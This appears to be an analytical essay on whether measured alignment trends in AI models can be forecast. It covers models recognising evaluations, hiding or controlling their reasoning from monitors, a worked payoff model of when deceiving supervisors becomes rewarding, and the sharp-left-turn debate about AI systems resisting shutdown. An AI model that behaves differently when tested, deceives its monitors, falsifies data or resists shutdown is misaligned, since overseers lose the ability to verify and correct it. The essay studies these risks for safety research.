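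More testing of the same kind would not reveal the error. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that a finite set of behavioral tests can't identify a model's alignment if its behavior depends on cues that distinguish tests from real use. The argument applies whether the model exploits the cues strategically or has merely learned quirks of the tests.

### Evidence from 2026

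Newer models are generally better at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Their AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. These scores measure how well models recognize tests when asked, but not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested.

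Even this ability is hard to track over time. Every model that judged the records rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than other models' conversations, and differences between the models that wrote the records accounted for 11 percent of the variation in ratings. A researcher who changed the mix of records between two studies could mistake the resulting shift in ratings for a change in awareness.

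More reinforcement learning seems to make models mention being tested more often. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) discuss two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of this training. The later version mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. The paper also cites work by AISI and the AI research company Goodfire that found that awareness of being tested inflates measured safety.

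Apollo's tests of Astra show how a model's awareness of being tested can make a low rate of misbehavior hard to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100, so Astra's rate was about 200 times lower. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 percent at the highest setting. Given this awareness and a testing period of only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

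Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside its models as well as in their answers. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that internal measurements linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 32 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. cheema also points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much. A forecaster would need to know both to correct the scores.

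A correction for test awareness might not carry over from one model to the next. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measured behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it. For Fable 5.2, the rates were 34 and 7 percent. A correction fitted to the older model would have been nearly useless for the newer one. The comparison covers only one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

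Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae describes a November 2026 study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior in a test called Respecting Warnings with their behavior in roughly comparable real coding sessions. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they thought the purpose was to see whether they would resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack.

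OpenAI's report on Astra includes a test with the same name. The failure rate was 64 percent for Sol and 19 percent for Astra. Some of this improvement could come from a better ability to infer what the test was for.

A model's awareness that it is being tested may not always distort the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on their behavior. It also cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A rising rate of awareness is therefore a reason to check a trend, but not enough to reject it.

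The best available check is to make tests out of real work, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding tasks. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of these simulations and Sol in 2.8 percent. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol, so expressed awareness can't explain the improvement. The simulation was also fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick the real continuation from a pair picked Astra's simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

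There may be no real tasks on which to base tests for the most serious risks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model that knew this could suspect from the task alone that it was being tested, however realistic the details were.

### Awareness that leaves no trace

Excluding runs in which a model shows awareness of being tested works only if the model's reasoning reveals that awareness. In one test by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, an agent had an incentive to falsify a log. Between the end of o3's ability-focused training and its release, the rate of metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and the rate of misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become better aligned or had stopped putting its reasoning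 about the test into words.

A model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model in its experiments internally distinguished testing from real use. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, internal measurements showed Anthropic's Mythos recognizing tests and adjusting its behavior without any sign of this in its reasoning.

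OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less useful than Sol's to a monitor trying to infer what the model did and why. Astra tended to write shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed. It was also much better at controlling its reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words or appearing to think about something else. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

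This control is an ability, and it would have been fairly easy to forecast. The odds of success grew about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 to Sol, and another elevenfold increase would have put Astra at 68 percent. That calculation was made in hindsight from two points. The trend also doesn't indicate a model's dispositions, such as whether it will use its control to hide misbehavior when nobody has asked it to.

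OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Monitors that could see Astra's actions also did much better. In a sabotage test, a sensitive monitor that could see everything the model wrote and did caught almost all successful sabotage. Astra also did not seem able to hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Still, OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon significantly reduce its confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehavior. Counting mentions of testing would then give forecasters a less sensitive measure with each new model.

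### When deception starts to pay

A disposition can also change abruptly because a different strategy becomes more rewarding. Steinhardt argues that many new behaviors appear when a complex heuristic starts to outperform a simple one. For example, writing out intermediate steps makes small models worse at many problems, because the steps they write mislead them, but makes large models better. In grokking, test accuracy similarly jumps when a general algorithm overtakes memorized answers.

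He applies this to deception, which he defines as fooling or manipulating a supervisor instead of doing the task, because the deception earns at least as much reward. The definition doesn't require intent. Suppose supervisors give a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, an undetected deceptive answer 6.5, and a detected one 1. Deception then scores higher on average only if it goes undetected more than about 91 percent of the time. Training would discourage a model from blatant deception until it could deceive very reliably, so the behavior might be almost absent until shortly before it became common. Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws could fail abruptly once models learn to manipulate a reward model, which fits this pattern.

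The jump is easier to see in a simplified example. Let honesty always pay 0.7. Deception pays 1 if it goes undetected and −1 if someone catches it, so if p is the chance of going undetected, its average payoff is 2p − 1. Suppose the model chooses by a softmax rule, which favors the better-paying option without always selecting it. A temperature of 0.05 sets how often it selects the worse one:

P(deception) = 1 / (1 + exp((0.7 − (2p − 1)) / 0.05)).

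| Chance of going undetected, p | Payoff of deception | Deceptive choices | Deceptive choices that someone catches, as a share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 12% | 2.4% |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 88% | 8.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 98% | 4.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 1.0% |

As p rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the deception rate rises from 12 to 88 percent. A forecaster who knew both payoffs and the temperature could predict this exactly, because the log-odds of deception are 40p − 34, a straight line that crosses zero at p = 0.85.

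Predicting deception requires knowing the payoffs as well as p. At p = 0.85, the model deceives 88 percent of the time if the true payoff for honesty is 0.6, and 12 percent of the time if it is 0.8. An error of 0.1 in either direction therefore makes the difference between occasional and near-constant deception. Researchers can read the rewards during training, but afterward there may be no explicit reward, and nobody knows how to determine from a network which outcomes it has come to favor.

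A forecaster could instead fit the line to observed rates of deception, but some deception goes unobserved. The last column of the table shows the rate a developer would observe, which rises at first, then falls from 8.8 to 1.0 percent of choices while actual deception approaches 100 percent. A developer who began measuring at p = 0.90 would see what looked like steady improvement.

One reply is that some real tasks are easier to deceive people about than others. Steinhardt acknowledges that deception would then appear first on the easiest tasks, so the overall rise would be more gradual. If p varies evenly across tasks, from 0.1 below its average to 0.1 above, the deception rate is 9 percent when the average is 0.75, and it climbs to 27, 50 and then 73 percent as the average rises to 0.90. This gives an earlier warning than in the table's example, if researchers know which tasks to check.

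Researchers can also estimate p by telling a model to deceive its monitors and counting how often it succeeds, as OpenAI did with Astra. They know when the model is trying to deceive because they told it to. Signs that a model has learned to identify flaws in its reward, such as the PRIME score, might also show that p is rising. These methods don't measure the payoff of honesty, which the comparison also requires.

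### Whether good trends will continue

People disagree about whether measured trends in alignment can ever be good evidence about much more capable systems. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system becomes able to work well in areas far beyond its training but its alignment does not extend to those areas.

Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so abilities tend to converge. He sees nothing comparable that would move a system's objectives toward the ones its developers want. His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored reproduction and gave our ancestors appetites that led to it. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they did not make it their overriding goal, and they invented contraception. Similarly, a system that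 had learned to accept being shut down in simple games might start to resist once it was capable enough to see that shutdown interferes with its objectives.

On this view, good measurements from weaker systems are not reassuring, because Soares expects alignment scores to improve before the break and create "a false sense of security". He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain ability thresholds without a break, but he doesn't specify the thresholds. He also admits that people who doubt his view now may go on doubting it until it is too late.

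A commenter on Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, makes the opposing case that abilities will grow gradually because improvement takes so much compute. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the compute needed for pretraining grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, which would mean that a 10 percent improvement takes almost seven times the compute. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that aligned the last one should mostly work on the next, and developers can fix gaps as they find them. The commenter makes an exception for AI systems that improve themselves, which could undermine the argument.

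Byrnes replies that the discontinuity he expects has little to do with compute. Human brains have barely changed in 100,000 years, but people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by accumulating knowledge and discarding mistakes, with no outside teacher. He wrote in 2025 that publicly available models did not learn in this open-ended way to any significant degree. His argument doesn't require an overnight change, and he expects the transition to take perhaps a couple of years. But he thinks we can't tell from how models behave before the transition whether alignment will survive it. The commenter agrees that this would be true if there were a real discontinuity, but says he would be surprised if one came without warning.

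Those who expect trends to continue have to show more than gradual growth in ability. In the deception example, p rises by only 0.05 at each step, but the behavior still jumps. They would need to find an alignment trend that holds when models don't recognize the tests, and to commit to a forecast for a future model before its training starts. The forecast would be most convincing if that model also used a new training method. OpenAI's deployment simulations don't meet this standard, because they run the new model itself and predict only how its behavior will carry over to real users.

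Those who expect a break have to say how anyone would recognize one. Byrnes's criterion is the more promising, because researchers could try to measure how much a system improves on its own after people stop supplying training data. If systems passed an agreed level of such improvement and remained well behaved in tests they did not recognize as tests, this would count against the prediction. Without an agreed level, the view is compatible with both good and bad trends and can't be used to predict a date or a lead time.

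Researchers could begin testing this on current systems by letting models learn on their own for increasingly long periods and checking whether alignment scores from the short periods predict those from the long ones. Byrnes could still object that this falls short of the kind of learning he means, so the two sides would have to agree on how to measure that kind of learning before seeing the results.
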